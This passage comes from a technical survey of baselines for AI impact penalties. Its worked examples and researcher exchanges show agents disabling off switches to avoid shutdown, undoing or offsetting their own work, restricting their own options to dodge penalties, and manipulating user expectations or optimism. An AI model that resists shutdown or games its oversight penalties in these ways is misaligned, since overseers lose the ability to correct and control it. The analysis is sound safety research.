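Finally, the proposal gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. An agent rewarded only once has nothing more to gain by staying on after it finishes its task, but an agent rewarded at every step loses all its future reward if someone turns it off. The agents that disabled their off switch in the 2018 test did so to finish a task, and under this proposal an agent would still have a reason to do it after finishing.

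Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem and that it calls for a new baseline that prevents undesirable offsetting but allows the desirable kind. The first two objections are matters of degree, and choosing the reward and β carefully could reduce them for a simple task. The shutdown objection is harder to avoid, because rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done is what removes its reason to offset.

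### Restarting the baseline at each reward

For cases where the designer can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests changing the baseline. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the program replaces the old reference state with a copy of the current state and simulates inaction from there. Krakovna stressed in a reply that the baseline is what follows from the rewarded state if the agent does nothing, not the rewarded state itself. Without this simulation, the agent would again have a reason to interfere with other people.

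This handles both examples correctly. The agent gets its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, so the new baseline starts with the vase safe, and the vase stays safe. The agent then gets a penalty for putting it back but not for leaving it off the belt. On the way to the shop, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so the baseline still starts from the house with the door shut. This gives the agent a reason to close the door.

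A restart could also remove the penalty for damage that has not happened yet. Suppose the wind doesn't start until after the agent has reached the shop. The restart would make the open door part of the new baseline, so the vase breaking would count as something that happens by default. At each restart and at the end of the episode, the program therefore has to compare two inaction rollouts, which are simulations of what happens next if the agent does nothing. One starts from the current state and the other from the old baseline. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the current state, so the agent gets the penalty before the baseline changes.

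The method works only if rewards are sparse and come only for completing the task. Designers often add small rewards for progress, such as a point for each step towards the shop, to help an agent learn. Each of these would restart the baseline, and the agent would get one soon after going through the open door. It would then have no reason to turn back and close the door. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would become the stepwise inaction baseline.

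Naiff and Goel describe another compromise, based on time instead of reward. The agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps, and the program compares the result with τ steps of inaction from the same point. The agent then has a reason to undo things it did within that window, such as opening the door, but not things it did years ago. Naiff and Goel consider short-term offsetting often desirable, and not too bad even when it isn't desirable. However, the agent gets no penalty for harm that appears only after the window closes, so a designer has to choose between catching slow harms and limiting how far back the agent will go to undo its work.

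### Dependence on elapsed time

The initial inaction baseline also makes learning harder. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The baseline breaks this assumption because computing it requires knowing how many steps have passed since the start.

In the earlier candle example, the agent's candle is medium at step 1 and the baseline candle is short, so the absolute penalty is 0.25. If the agent then puts its candle out, it is still medium at step 2, but the baseline candle has burnt out and the penalty rises to 0.5. A learning algorithm that keeps one estimate of the value of a medium candle would get different rewards for the same state at different times. The designer could solve this by including the reference state in what the agent observes, but the agent would then have to learn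 about pairs of states instead of single ones.

Krakovna, posting as Vika, offers two ways to restore the Markov property. One is to pick a single state at random from the simulated course of inaction and use it as the baseline for the whole episode. But the chosen state then no longer matches the current time. If it comes from before the customer eats the sushi, the eaten sushi will later count as a loss, and the agent again has a reason to stop the customer from eating it.

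The other is to compute one penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a simulation of the agent's whole policy with a simulation of inaction. A reader, Flo, asked how this would help, since the penalty would depend on everything the agent might do, which standard methods don't handle easily. Krakovna replied that the program could choose a random number N, simulate both policies for N steps and compare the two resulting states. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment, one that predicts the result of every action. Simulating inaction requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

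### Dynamic inconsistency

Stuart Armstrong has argued that penalties of this kind make an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its current preferences differ from its future ones. One sign of this is that the agent is willing to restrict its own later choices. In an ordinary environment that should never be worthwhile, because the agent can decline any action it doesn't want to take. Armstrong first made the argument about the stepwise inaction baseline, then extended it to the starting state and initial inaction baselines.

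In his example, a robot on a grid gets a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which pays p the first time the robot stands on a red button. The robot starts seven moves from the red button. With either baseline the imaginary robot stays where it is, so when the real robot is n moves from the red button, its penalty is

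p·|γ^7 − γ^n|

The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves and passes within three squares of the red button. The long route takes 46 moves and stays at least seven squares from the red button. With p = 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty at the direct route's nearest point to the red button is 0.73 − 0.48 = 0.25.

Now suppose that the robot can block itself from moving south for several turns without losing any reward, and that the red button is three squares south of the nearest point. If the block still has four turns left when the robot gets there, the robot would need four turns of waiting and three moves to reach the button. The total is seven turns, the same as in the baseline, so the penalty there is 0. The robot therefore has a reason to block itself, and would even give up a little reward to do so.

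The robot never intended to go to the red button, but it gives up that move anyway because the penalty depends on what it could do. People who restrict themselves in advance usually do so to prevent something they expect to be tempted by. Armstrong's general worry about inconsistent agents is that others can exploit them by charging for restrictions that bring them no real benefit.

The example depends on the penalty being absolute. Moving closer to the red button makes the auxiliary goal easier to achieve, and a truncated penalty ignores such gains. With these two baselines, a truncated penalty would therefore give the robot no reason to block itself, but it would also do nothing to stop the robot from gaining power.

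A reply written for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, noted that agents with a Markov reward are normally consistent over time. The example is an exception because the formal model leaves out the block. If the designer adds it, the state has to record whether the robot is blocked, and the robot then chooses between states as usual. But the reward now depends on whether the robot has restricted itself, which a designer would not want.

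In a follow-up, Armstrong reached a similar conclusion and found that the inconsistency comes from the deviation measure. Attainable utility is the best the agent could do with its available actions, so removing actions changes the penalty. If the measure didn't depend on the agent's possible actions, a penalty with a fixed or simulated baseline would be an ordinary reward function and the agent would be consistent. He added that this consistency can be a technicality, because an agent can get the same result by putting itself in a state where some actions no longer work, such as by breaking its own legs, and the formal model treats that as a normal choice.

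Another commenter thought it could sometimes be good for an agent to be willing to restrict itself, since it might accept narrow, specialised power instead of general power. They also saw the inconsistency as a sign of a key problem in measuring impact.

How much this matters in practice depends partly on what calculates the penalty. According to one reply, if a separate program does it and always assumes that the agent has its full set of actions, the agent gains nothing by blocking itself. The trick works only if the agent can get that program to treat some of its options as given up. An agent that could do so might also commit to always following the plan with the lowest penalty. If the program accepted that commitment, it would leave the high-penalty actions out of its calculation, and the agent could avoid the penalty without giving anything up.

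## Using the outcome if the agent had skipped its last action

An agent with the initial inaction baseline pays for a lasting change again at every step, which is why it may put a rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It replaces only the agent's last action with a no-op:

s'_t = s_t^(t−1) = I(s_{t−1})

As before, I(s) is the state that follows s after one step of doing nothing. The program simulates this step from the last real state and compares the result with the state that the agent's action produced.

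In a world without chance events, an agent that does nothing ends up in the baseline state, so it never gets a penalty for inaction. It also has no reason to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, if the customer would eat the dish without the agent's last action, the baseline includes this, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen.

The baseline depends only on the previous state, so computing it doesn't require tracking how long the agent has been running. The penalty therefore keeps the Markov property, which the initial inaction baseline breaks. Turner and colleagues also prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still converges when their penalty is part of the reward.

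### Paying once for each change

The rescued vase example shows how this baseline removes offsetting. The example uses the same three states as before (on the belt, off the belt and broken), with reachability discounted at 0.9, an absolute penalty and β = 1. It ignores the belt's movement during the rescue to keep the arithmetic short. When the agent lifts the vase off, the baseline is a vase still on the belt, two steps from breaking. The reachabilities of the three states are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from the baseline, and 0.9, 1 and 0.73 from the real state. The average difference is about 0.09, and the agent receives this penalty once, in the same step as its reward of 50.

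At the next step, the baseline starts from a vase that is already off the belt. If the agent does nothing, the real state and the baseline are the same, so the penalty is 0 and stays there. If it puts the vase back, it receives a second penalty and gains nothing. With the initial inaction baseline, the same agent received a penalty of 0.72 at every step once the baseline vase had broken. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent now receives the penalty for a change at the same time as the reward for it, so it has nothing to gain by undoing the change later.

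The agent also loses its reason to interfere with how people respond to it. Suppose again that a robot buys eggs and its owner wants to make an omelette. Once the eggs are in the kitchen, the owner will cook them whether or not the robot does anything more, so the robot can't lower its penalty by keeping the owner away. Turner and colleagues intended this. Their baseline assumes that people and other processes keep changing the world in response to what the agent does, and that the agent should let them.

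### Delayed effects

Many actions do their damage later, and a comparison of one step at a time can miss it. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building:

1. The agent lets go. The real vase is in the air and the baseline vase is still in the agent's hands. Neither is broken.
2. The vase falls. Each new baseline starts from a vase that is already in the air, so the baseline vase falls too.
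3. The vase hits the ground. It would have done so even if the agent had skipped its last action, so the baseline vase is also broken and the penalty is 0.

How much the penalty misses depends on the deviation measure. Reachability accounts for later effects because it depends on the best the agent could do from a state onwards. If nobody can catch a falling vase, every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, so relative reachability gives a penalty then. It misses damage that the agent could still prevent but doesn't. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent could take the vase off again until it reaches the end, so with undiscounted reachability it has lost nothing. When the vase breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, so the agent gets no penalty then either.

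Turner and colleagues describe the same problem in an example with an off switch. Their agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is the earlier one that rewards staying on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, this goal is again worth 250. If it does nothing at that step, it can still disable the switch at the next one, so by their calculation the goal is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

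### Inaction rollouts

The solution is to compare two inaction rollouts at every step, one from the real state and one from the baseline state. If the agent has just let go of the vase, the vase breaks in the first rollout and stays whole in the second, so the agent immediately gets the penalty for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment. In their experiments, the program simulated the agent's action followed by no-ops up to time step 9, then compared the attainable utilities there. An agent that has disabled its off switch is still running at that point, while the agent in the baseline rollout is off, so the penalty is large. An agent that lets its operators shut it down receives no penalty, because it is also shut down in the baseline. With the previous-state baseline, its penalty would have been 250.

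A single comparison is easy to compute, but it misses any damage that happens after the chosen moment. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole rollout. Let V_x(s) be the reachability of x from s if the target x is a state, or the attainable utility of x from s if it is a goal. The rollout value is

RV_x(s_t) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_x(s_{t+k}^(t))

where k runs from 0 upwards and s_{t+k}^(t) is the state k steps into the rollout. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later states count for less. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation measure then uses rollout values in place of the ordinary ones:

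d(s_t; s'_t) = Σ_x w_x · f(RV_x(s'_t) − RV_x(s_t))

Here w_x is the weight on target x, usually 1 divided by the number of targets, and f either truncates the difference or takes its absolute value. In a world without chance events, the program doesn't have to simulate every rollout to the end, because each rollout value follows from the one a step later:

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · V_x(s) + γ · RV_x(I(s))

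Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, where it will break two steps later, and let x be the state in which the vase is safely off the belt. With undiscounted reachability, V_x is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. If γ is 0.9, the rollout value from the real state is 0.1 · (1 + 0.9), or 0.19. In the baseline the vase stays off the belt, so the rollout value is 1. The loss is therefore 0.81, while the comparison without rollouts gave 0.

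The loss of 0.81 is 0.9², and in general damage that comes k steps later counts for γ^k of its full amount. Damage 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its full amount when γ is 0.9, and about 60% when γ is 0.99. The designer therefore implicitly decides how much slow damage matters when choosing the discount factor γ.

Long rollouts can also make it hard for the agent to do anything. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so a tiny disturbance now can make a large difference later. An agent with a very good physics model might predict that crossing the room will change the weather. Every action would then lead to a very different future from inaction. A high penalty weight would stop the agent from acting, while a weight low enough to let it act may no longer prevent real damage.

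Lindner and colleagues consider this most serious when the environment is sensitive to actions that almost every task requires, such as moving. If it is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, a strong penalty hinders normal work less. The agent has to predict side effects to avoid them, so making it worse at prediction would not be a good solution. They think the deviation measure has to distinguish a change in the weather from a hurricane.

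### The red light

A rollout is computed as if the agent will do nothing from now on. This assumption is wrong when a task requires the agent to start something risky and then keep it under control. In another of Vika's examples, an agent has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian on the way. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed, so doing nothing means driving through the light and hitting the pedestrian. The agent should stop at the light and then set off again.

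Some invented numbers show what the stepwise baseline rewards instead. Suppose that reaching B gives a reward of 20, that stopping at the light reduces the reward by 1 because of the lost time, and that the pedestrian has crossed by the time the car sets off again. Suppose also that the collision counts as a deviation of 10, that β is 1, and that there is no discounting and there are no other effects.

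| Plan | Task reward | Penalty for accelerating | Penalty at the light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the light | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop at the light, truncated penalty | 19 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Stop at the light, absolute penalty | 19 | 10 | 10 | −1 |

When the car accelerates, the pedestrian gets hit in the rollout from the moving car but not in the rollout from the parked car, so the agent gets a penalty of 10, whether or not it later stops. At the light, the baseline is a car that keeps moving, so driving on matches the baseline and gets no penalty. Stopping saves the pedestrian, but a truncated penalty gives no credit for that gain, and an absolute penalty counts it as a deviation of 10. Vika notes that the agent would probably get a penalty for stopping.

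No value of β makes the agent drive safely. The penalty for accelerating is the same whether the agent then stops or drives on, and stopping never incurs a smaller penalty than driving on. If β is below 2, the agent drives through the light, and if β is above 2, it never leaves A.

With the initial inaction baseline, the car is still at A and the pedestrian is unharmed. The agent would get a penalty of 10 at every step after a collision, so it stops at the light. This is a form of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own acceleration, and here offsetting is what the designer wants.

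In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows the need for information about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon that flies off the road is fine. Vika replied that the deviation measure should handle this distinction, because killing the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon. The example is meant to show that the agent should have a reason to undo any delayed effect it sets in motion, which the stepwise baseline doesn't provide.

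Armstrong also thought the example showed that the penalty has the dynamic inconsistency described earlier, in which an agent gains by restricting its own later choices. If the agent fitted the car with a device that brakes automatically at red lights, the car would stop in the rollout, so the agent would incur no penalty for accelerating. If the agent merely plans to brake, it still incurs the penalty, because the rollout doesn't include its plans.

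Similarly, Lindner and colleagues point out that the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the front door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. If a spring closed the door, the vase would survive in the rollout and the agent would receive no penalty for it. This baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to take precautions that work without further action from it.

### Damage and repair over many steps

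The two inaction baselines also differ in how much an agent pays for gradual damage. Imagine a robot in a warehouse with 100 shelves. At each of 50 steps, it leaves a box in front of a different shelf. Count each blocked shelf as one lost option in 100 until someone moves the box, set β to 1, and let later penalties count as much as earlier ones. (Undiscounted reachability would not count a shelf as lost if the robot could still clear it, so this is a simpler measure.)

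With the stepwise baseline, the robot's last action always makes a difference of one shelf. It pays 0.01 at each step and 0.50 in total. With the initial inaction baseline, all 100 shelves are still open in the reference state, so the robot pays 0.01 at step 1, 0.02 at step 2 and so on up to 0.50 at step 50:

0.01 · (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 12.75

The robot is penalized for each blocked shelf again at every later step, so its total penalty is more than 25 times what the stepwise baseline would give for the same damage. A shelf blocked at step 1 adds 0.50 to the penalty by step 50, whereas a shelf blocked at step 50 adds only 0.01. The robot therefore has a reason to delay damage until just before the episode ends. With the stepwise baseline, a blocked shelf adds 0.01 whenever the robot blocks it.

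Now suppose that the robot has 50 more steps, in which it can either do nothing or clear one shelf at each step. It would pay these penalties:

| Steps 51 to 100 | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 25.00 |
| Clears all 50 shelves, truncated penalty | 0 | 12.25 |
| Clears all 50 shelves, absolute penalty | 0.50 | 12.25 |

With the initial inaction baseline, clearing the shelves lowers the robot's penalty by 12.75, and by another 0.50 for every step after that. With the stepwise baseline, clearing them doesn't undo the 0.50 penalty the robot has already received. If the penalty is absolute, the robot receives the same penalty for clearing the shelves as it did for blocking them. Raising β makes the robot more reluctant to block shelves but never gives it a reason to clear them, and with an absolute penalty it also increases the penalty for clearing them.

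Whether this is a fault depends on what the agent would undo. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo its past work, so the harmful reversals that Naiff and Goel worry about don't happen. But it also gives the agent no reason to repair damage it should repair.

Turner and colleagues' own formula gives slightly different numbers, because it divides the penalty by the total the agent could still achieve after a no-op. If each open shelf is a goal worth 1, the penalty is 1/100 for blocking the first shelf, 1/51 for the fiftieth, and about 0.69 for all fifty together. The penalty for each lost option therefore grows as fewer options remain.

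The division also affects whether an agent finishes its task. In most of the gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so the agent loses all the auxiliary reward it could still have collected after a no-op. The penalty before weighting is therefore exactly 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

### Recent uses and what they assume about the no-op

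Researchers still use Turner and colleagues' formula. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the penalty relative to a baseline action a_0 and keeps the absolute value, partly so that the agent has no incentive to preserve particular capabilities. The definition requires only that a_0 is one of the agent's actions, so the designer has to choose a sensible default.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of the penalty to help make an assistant corrigible, which means that it accepts correction and shutdown. In the simplest setting, the assistant makes one move. It can act, wait for a human's approval or turn itself off. The assistant can't observe the full state of the world, so it has a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state. The penalty compares this with b', the belief it would have after its move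 and any human reply:

(1/k) · Σ_i |E_b[u_i] − E_b'[u_i]|

Each of the k auxiliary goals u_i gives every state a score between 0 and 1, and E is the expected score under a belief. Suppose one of three goals is to have a working off switch. If a move would reduce the assistant's confidence that the switch works from 90% to 60% and leave the other two expected scores unchanged, the penalty is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

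In this setting, the assistant can't choose the no-op, which by definition leaves the world unchanged. The belief after a no-op is therefore the current belief, so this baseline is the same as the previous-state baseline. That matters little in a single round where nothing else changes, but in a world with clocks or a sushi belt, the assistant would be penalized for changes it did not cause.

Nayebi also ranks the impact penalty above the task but below deference to humans, access to the off switch and truthfulness. Nayebi sets the weights so that even the smallest possible impact penalty outweighs any possible gain in task reward. No task reward can therefore justify an avoidable impact, whereas with the β-weighted penalty in the earlier examples, a large enough reward could justify breaking eggs.

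In a version with many rounds, the assistant can have a real no-op, and the world can change while the assistant does nothing. Nayebi uses this no-op to limit increases in a meter, between 0 and 1, that tracks how much control humans have lost. The assistant may not make any move expected to raise the meter more than a no-op would. The designer decides how much each action raises the meter. If the designer assumes that human control slips by 0.01 per step when the assistant does nothing, the assistant may also reduce human control by 0.01 with every move. Delegating work to another agent can weaken a stepwise baseline, because the outcome of the first agent doing nothing then includes whatever the second agent goes on to do.

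Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, use a no-op that the agent can actually take. They base their gridworld on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step. It can move, smash all the vats next to it or stay where it is, and staying put is the no-op. The side-effect penalty uses N random reward functions:

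(1/N) · Σ_i |min(0, Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅))|

Q_i(s, a) is the agent's estimate of how much of the i-th random reward it could collect if it took action a in state s, and ∅ is the no-op. Taking the minimum with 0 truncates the penalty.

Only the agent moves in this world, and a vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it. The no-op therefore leaves everything unchanged, as Nayebi's does, and there are no delayed effects for the penalty to miss. If smashing a vat caused a flood an hour later, the method would need rollouts.

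The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to rescue anyone, because the trapped person would stay in the vat if the agent did nothing. Tong and colleagues therefore add a second term that compares the same two actions from the trapped person's position. This term counts gains as well as losses, so the agent earns a reward for freeing the person.

They tested this in four layouts with a trapped person, measuring how often agents rescued the person in the last 100 episodes of training. Agents with only the task reward and the side-effect penalty did so in at most 0.3% of episodes. Adding the second term raised the rate to at least 99.5%. The layouts are very small and the trapped person never moves, but the result fits the formula.

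## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines need a default policy, the behaviour that counts as doing nothing. In the formulas, it is part of the function I. The choice is easy in a gridworld, because the agent can stay on its square and nothing goes wrong. A car on a bend has no equally obvious way to do nothing, and neither does a program that has moved half a company's records to a new database. The designer has to pick a default, and the same action can incur a large penalty under one default and none under another.

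### Switching off for one step

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) define the no-op as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. This definition requires very little of the designer. It is also harmless for a wheeled robot in an empty room, since the robot just stands there.

Some machines need power to stay still. A walking robot falls over when it loses power, and a robot holding a vase may drop it. If the baseline robot drops the vase, the real robot can drop it on purpose without a penalty. A designer who wants the baseline robot to hold on to the vase has to define the no-op as keeping the current position, which takes a small amount of control.

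For an agent that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest that doing nothing could mean outputting an empty string. An empty string does no harm by itself, but it leaves whatever the agent has started unfinished. If the agent stops after moving 600 of 1,000 customer records, the baseline already contains a broken database, so careless work on the other 400 adds little to the penalty. Naiff and Goel observe that the same problem arises in any task that takes a series of actions and where stopping suddenly does harm.

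Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The rollout formula from the previous section gives a penalty close to zero. Suppose the goal is to have clean seats, coffee stains them permanently, and the car crashes three steps after the agent stops driving. With γ at 0.99, the rollout value of clean seats in the baseline is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03, because the seats stay clean for only three steps. After a spill the value is 0, so the loss is 0.03. In a parked car, the same spill would cause a loss of 1.

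The same reduction applies to anything the crash would destroy, including the passengers. Damage the crash would not have caused, such as hitting a cyclist with the empty cup, still incurs the full penalty.

The no-op also distorts the rollout that starts from the agent's own action. For example, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing if the rollout uses only no-ops, so Lindner and colleagues suggest a different rollout policy, such as the agent's current policy.

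This would partly fix the red-light example. An agent that planned to stop at the light would no longer get a penalty for accelerating, because the car would also stop in the rollout of its plan. With a truncated penalty, stopping would be worth 19 and driving through 10. With an absolute penalty, stopping would be worth only 9, because the baseline at the light is still a car that rolls on into the pedestrian, so the agent would still drive through.

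### Never having been deployed

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* uses a different default, in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. Armstrong and Levinstein define it with conditional probabilities, which only make sense if the AI has some chance of staying off. So they imagine sending the start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which might block it. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given that the gas blocks the signal. The chance of blocking can be extremely small, so the designers can still expect to use their AI.

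The source of the randomness matters, because conditioning on an event also raises the probability of whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose the gas blocks the signal once in a million attempts, but a power cut does so once in a thousand. Then about 99.9% of the worlds in which the AI stays off are worlds with a power cut, and the penalty would compare the AI's effects with a blackout. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that a causal or counterfactual comparison might be better than conditional probability, but they use conditional probability for simplicity.

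Another difficulty is that if the AI doesn't turn on, its designers will probably try again. An hour later the baseline would contain the same AI doing the same things, so even a catastrophe could count as low impact because it would happen in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI could be made to ignore these later attempts, but they don't work out how.

In a chaotic world, using a distribution instead of a single course of events keeps unpredictable effects from counting as large impacts. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If nobody could have predicted this from the breakfast, the odds for Alice are about the same with and without the AI, so its impact counts as low. Lindner and colleagues recommend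 building this comparison of probabilities into a penalty, and in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

### Why an idle agent is different from no agent

People change their behaviour because an agent is there, even if it does nothing. A family that buys a robot to water the plants may stop watering them itself. If the robot then does nothing, the plants die, whereas without the robot the family would have gone on watering them.

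| | Default: robot present but idle | Default: robot never deployed |
|---|---|---|
| The plants in the baseline | Dead | Alive |
| Penalty if the real robot lets them die | None | For the dead plants |
| Penalty if the real robot waters them | None if truncated, for the live plants if absolute | None |

If the default is a world where the robot was never deployed, the robot can incur a penalty for standing still, because the family relied on it to look after the plants. That seems right for the plants, but the same rule covers every other change the robot's arrival causes. If the family takes longer holidays because the robot is looking after the house, those holidays count as part of its impact, and it can lower its penalty by discouraging them.

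Armstrong and Levinstein propose to reduce this difference by putting the AI in a sealed box, so that people can't see whether it is running and any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence. They also leave out of the comparison any variable that depends directly on whether the AI is on. This excludes the AI's own electricity use, but the electricity use of a whole county might be suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The box doesn't help with a household robot, which can't be hidden from the people who live with it.

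The two defaults also need different models. A no-op is one of the agent's actions, so a program can learn its effects by watching what happens when the agent takes it. Marklund and colleagues model the world without the agent using a separate table of transition probabilities that belongs to no action. The agent can't choose to produce this world, and a program can't learn the table from records of no-ops, because the agent was present every time. Marklund and colleagues treat the designer as uncertain about these probabilities, either because the designer doesn't know how the world works or because they haven't had time to specify it precisely.

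### What people expected the agent to do

In an exchange about what makes an event feel impactful to a person, Krakovna proposed the stepwise inaction baseline for measuring what one agent does to another. Shah replied that in traffic this means comparing every other driver with a driver in a coma. The baseline would then be full of accidents and traffic jams, so other drivers would count as having a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive.

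Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline was probably not the final answer. She pointed out that with the initial inaction baseline, the other driver would never have left the garage. Shah doubted that this was any better. Someone would have to decide when a person's inaction should start, and the roads would always be empty in that baseline, so people would constantly feel an impact from not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

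How empty the roads are in the baseline depends on whose driving it leaves out. If the penalty applies to a single self-driving car, the baseline is a world with one fewer car, which is almost the same as the actual world. The roads are empty only if the baseline removes every driver, as it would for an agent that drives every car in a city.

Shah suggests using what people expected the agent to do as the default. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls unconscious and causes an accident has a large one. For the strangers on the crowded bus, this default gives the same result as the stepwise baseline, because passengers don't usually expect a particular stranger to step on their foot.

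Krakovna objected that this is also a counterfactual, since someone has to model how the world would have gone if it had unfolded as expected. It also requires a lot of information from people, which is subjective and may be hard to get. People may not have one definite expectation. Krakovna said that when somebody's behaviour surprises her, she often also thinks she should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there is no clear way to write his default as code, and thought that perhaps no natural baseline exists. But he did think the driving case counted against using the stepwise baseline to prevent catastrophes.

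Another weakness of basing a penalty on expectations is that the agent can change them. If a robot breaks a cup every morning, its owners will soon expect a broken cup, and breaking one will no longer incur a penalty. An agent could get the same result faster by announcing the damage in advance.

### Handing the decision to a person

Another default is to let a person take over. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed what she calls the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. In her setting the user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or lets the user act, and the baseline is what would happen if the user kept the controls throughout. For any moment T at which someone might check the result, she requires

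E_υ[(E_user[V_υ(T)] − E_AI[V_υ(T)])₊] ≤ ε

υ is one way the world might be, and E_υ averages over the AI's beliefs about which one is real. V_υ(T) is how good the situation at T is from the user's point of view. The inner averages are for the user acting alone and for the AI in control. The sign ₊ turns negative numbers into 0, and ε is a small limit.

Suppose the AI considers two worlds equally likely. It would do better than the user by 10 in one and worse by 2 in the other. On average it would gain 4, but the left side of the formula is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, because a gain in one world doesn't cancel a shortfall in the other. The principle resembles a truncated penalty in this respect, but it measures value to the user instead of options, and it limits the expected shortfall instead of penalizing it.

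This default works on the winding road if the user can drive. The baseline car then stays on the road with clean seats, so the spilled coffee counts in full.

The AI can always satisfy the principle by never taking the controls, but then it would be useless. Kosoy therefore sketches an AI that samples several actions the user could plausibly have taken and chooses the one that would leave the user most optimistic about the task. The danger is that it chooses an action that makes the user wrongly optimistic, such as taking a drug. If the user had a 1% chance of doing this, an AI that chooses the best of five samples would do it with a probability of at most 5%.

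The method needs a good model of the user's behaviour and reliable reports of how the task is going. It also works less well for tasks the user can't do, which are often the ones people want an AI for. Kosoy answers that a user who expects to fail eventually doesn't usually expect to fail soon, so the AI can act briefly, let the user judge the new situation, and then act again. That isn't possible in a moving car. If the only person in it can't drive, the baseline is again a crash and the coffee again counts for almost nothing.

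### Policies written or trained in advance

For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default, but add that such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues find the same difficulty in all continuous-control tasks, in which the agent must keep acting to keep the situation safe. A cleaning robot can usually stop safely at any time, but a car on a motorway can't. Starting the inaction at deployment doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, the initial inaction baseline also leads to a crash.

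Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy they know to be safe, but this can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible. In 2021 they called designing safe baselines for these tasks an open problem that researchers have to solve before they can use impact penalties in them.

A general solution is hard to find because a safe default depends on the machine. A car can pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands and a ventilator has to keep pumping. These defaults all stop things people care about from getting worse. Defining a safe default this way would require information about human preferences, which impact penalties are meant to do without. An expert can specify the default for one machine, but any mistake becomes part of the baseline. If a car's default is to pull over into a cycle lane, the agent can block the lane without a penalty.

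Turner has suggested using a simple trained policy as the default. This replaces the expert's rules with learning, but someone still has to choose what the policy learns from. If it were trained on drivers who often scrape the kerb, scraping the kerb would carry no penalty.

The default policy also shouldn't be too good at the agent's own task. In the vase example, a default trained to get from A to B as quickly as possible would break the vase on the way, so the agent would get no penalty for breaking it. A useful default has to be competent enough to avoid accidents without pursuing the task, and a designer has to draw that line separately for each kind of work.

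### Defaults fixed by contract

Software agents often have an easier way to hold back, because an unsent email can wait. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses this to put an insurance-style price on each action. A contract first identifies a no-op. An action has a price only if its effect on things such as accounts, databases or messages to outsiders differs from the no-op's, and if the agent can't undo that effect freely and at once. For each of these actions, the contract also names a safe default, which is the action that keeps the same intent with the least outside commitment. Chen's examples are:

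| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a paper trade, which involves no money |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed change without making it |

The charge for an action a with safe default a⁰ is

c(a) = ρ(L after a) − ρ(L after a⁰)

L is the eventual loss, and ρ turns an uncertain loss into one number. The calculation assumes that the agent follows the same fixed continuation policy after either action, whereas in an inaction rollout the agent freezes. If the difference is negative, the charge is 0. Chen's reference version of ρ is (1/θ)·ln E[e^(θL)], where θ is above 0, and it gives large losses more weight than an ordinary average does.

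Suppose an agent is about to pay a $1,000 invoice, with a 1% chance that it is fraudulent and the money is lost. With θ at 0.001, the risk of paying is 1,000 · ln(0.99 + 0.01e), or about $17. Drafting the payment risks nothing, so the charge is $17.
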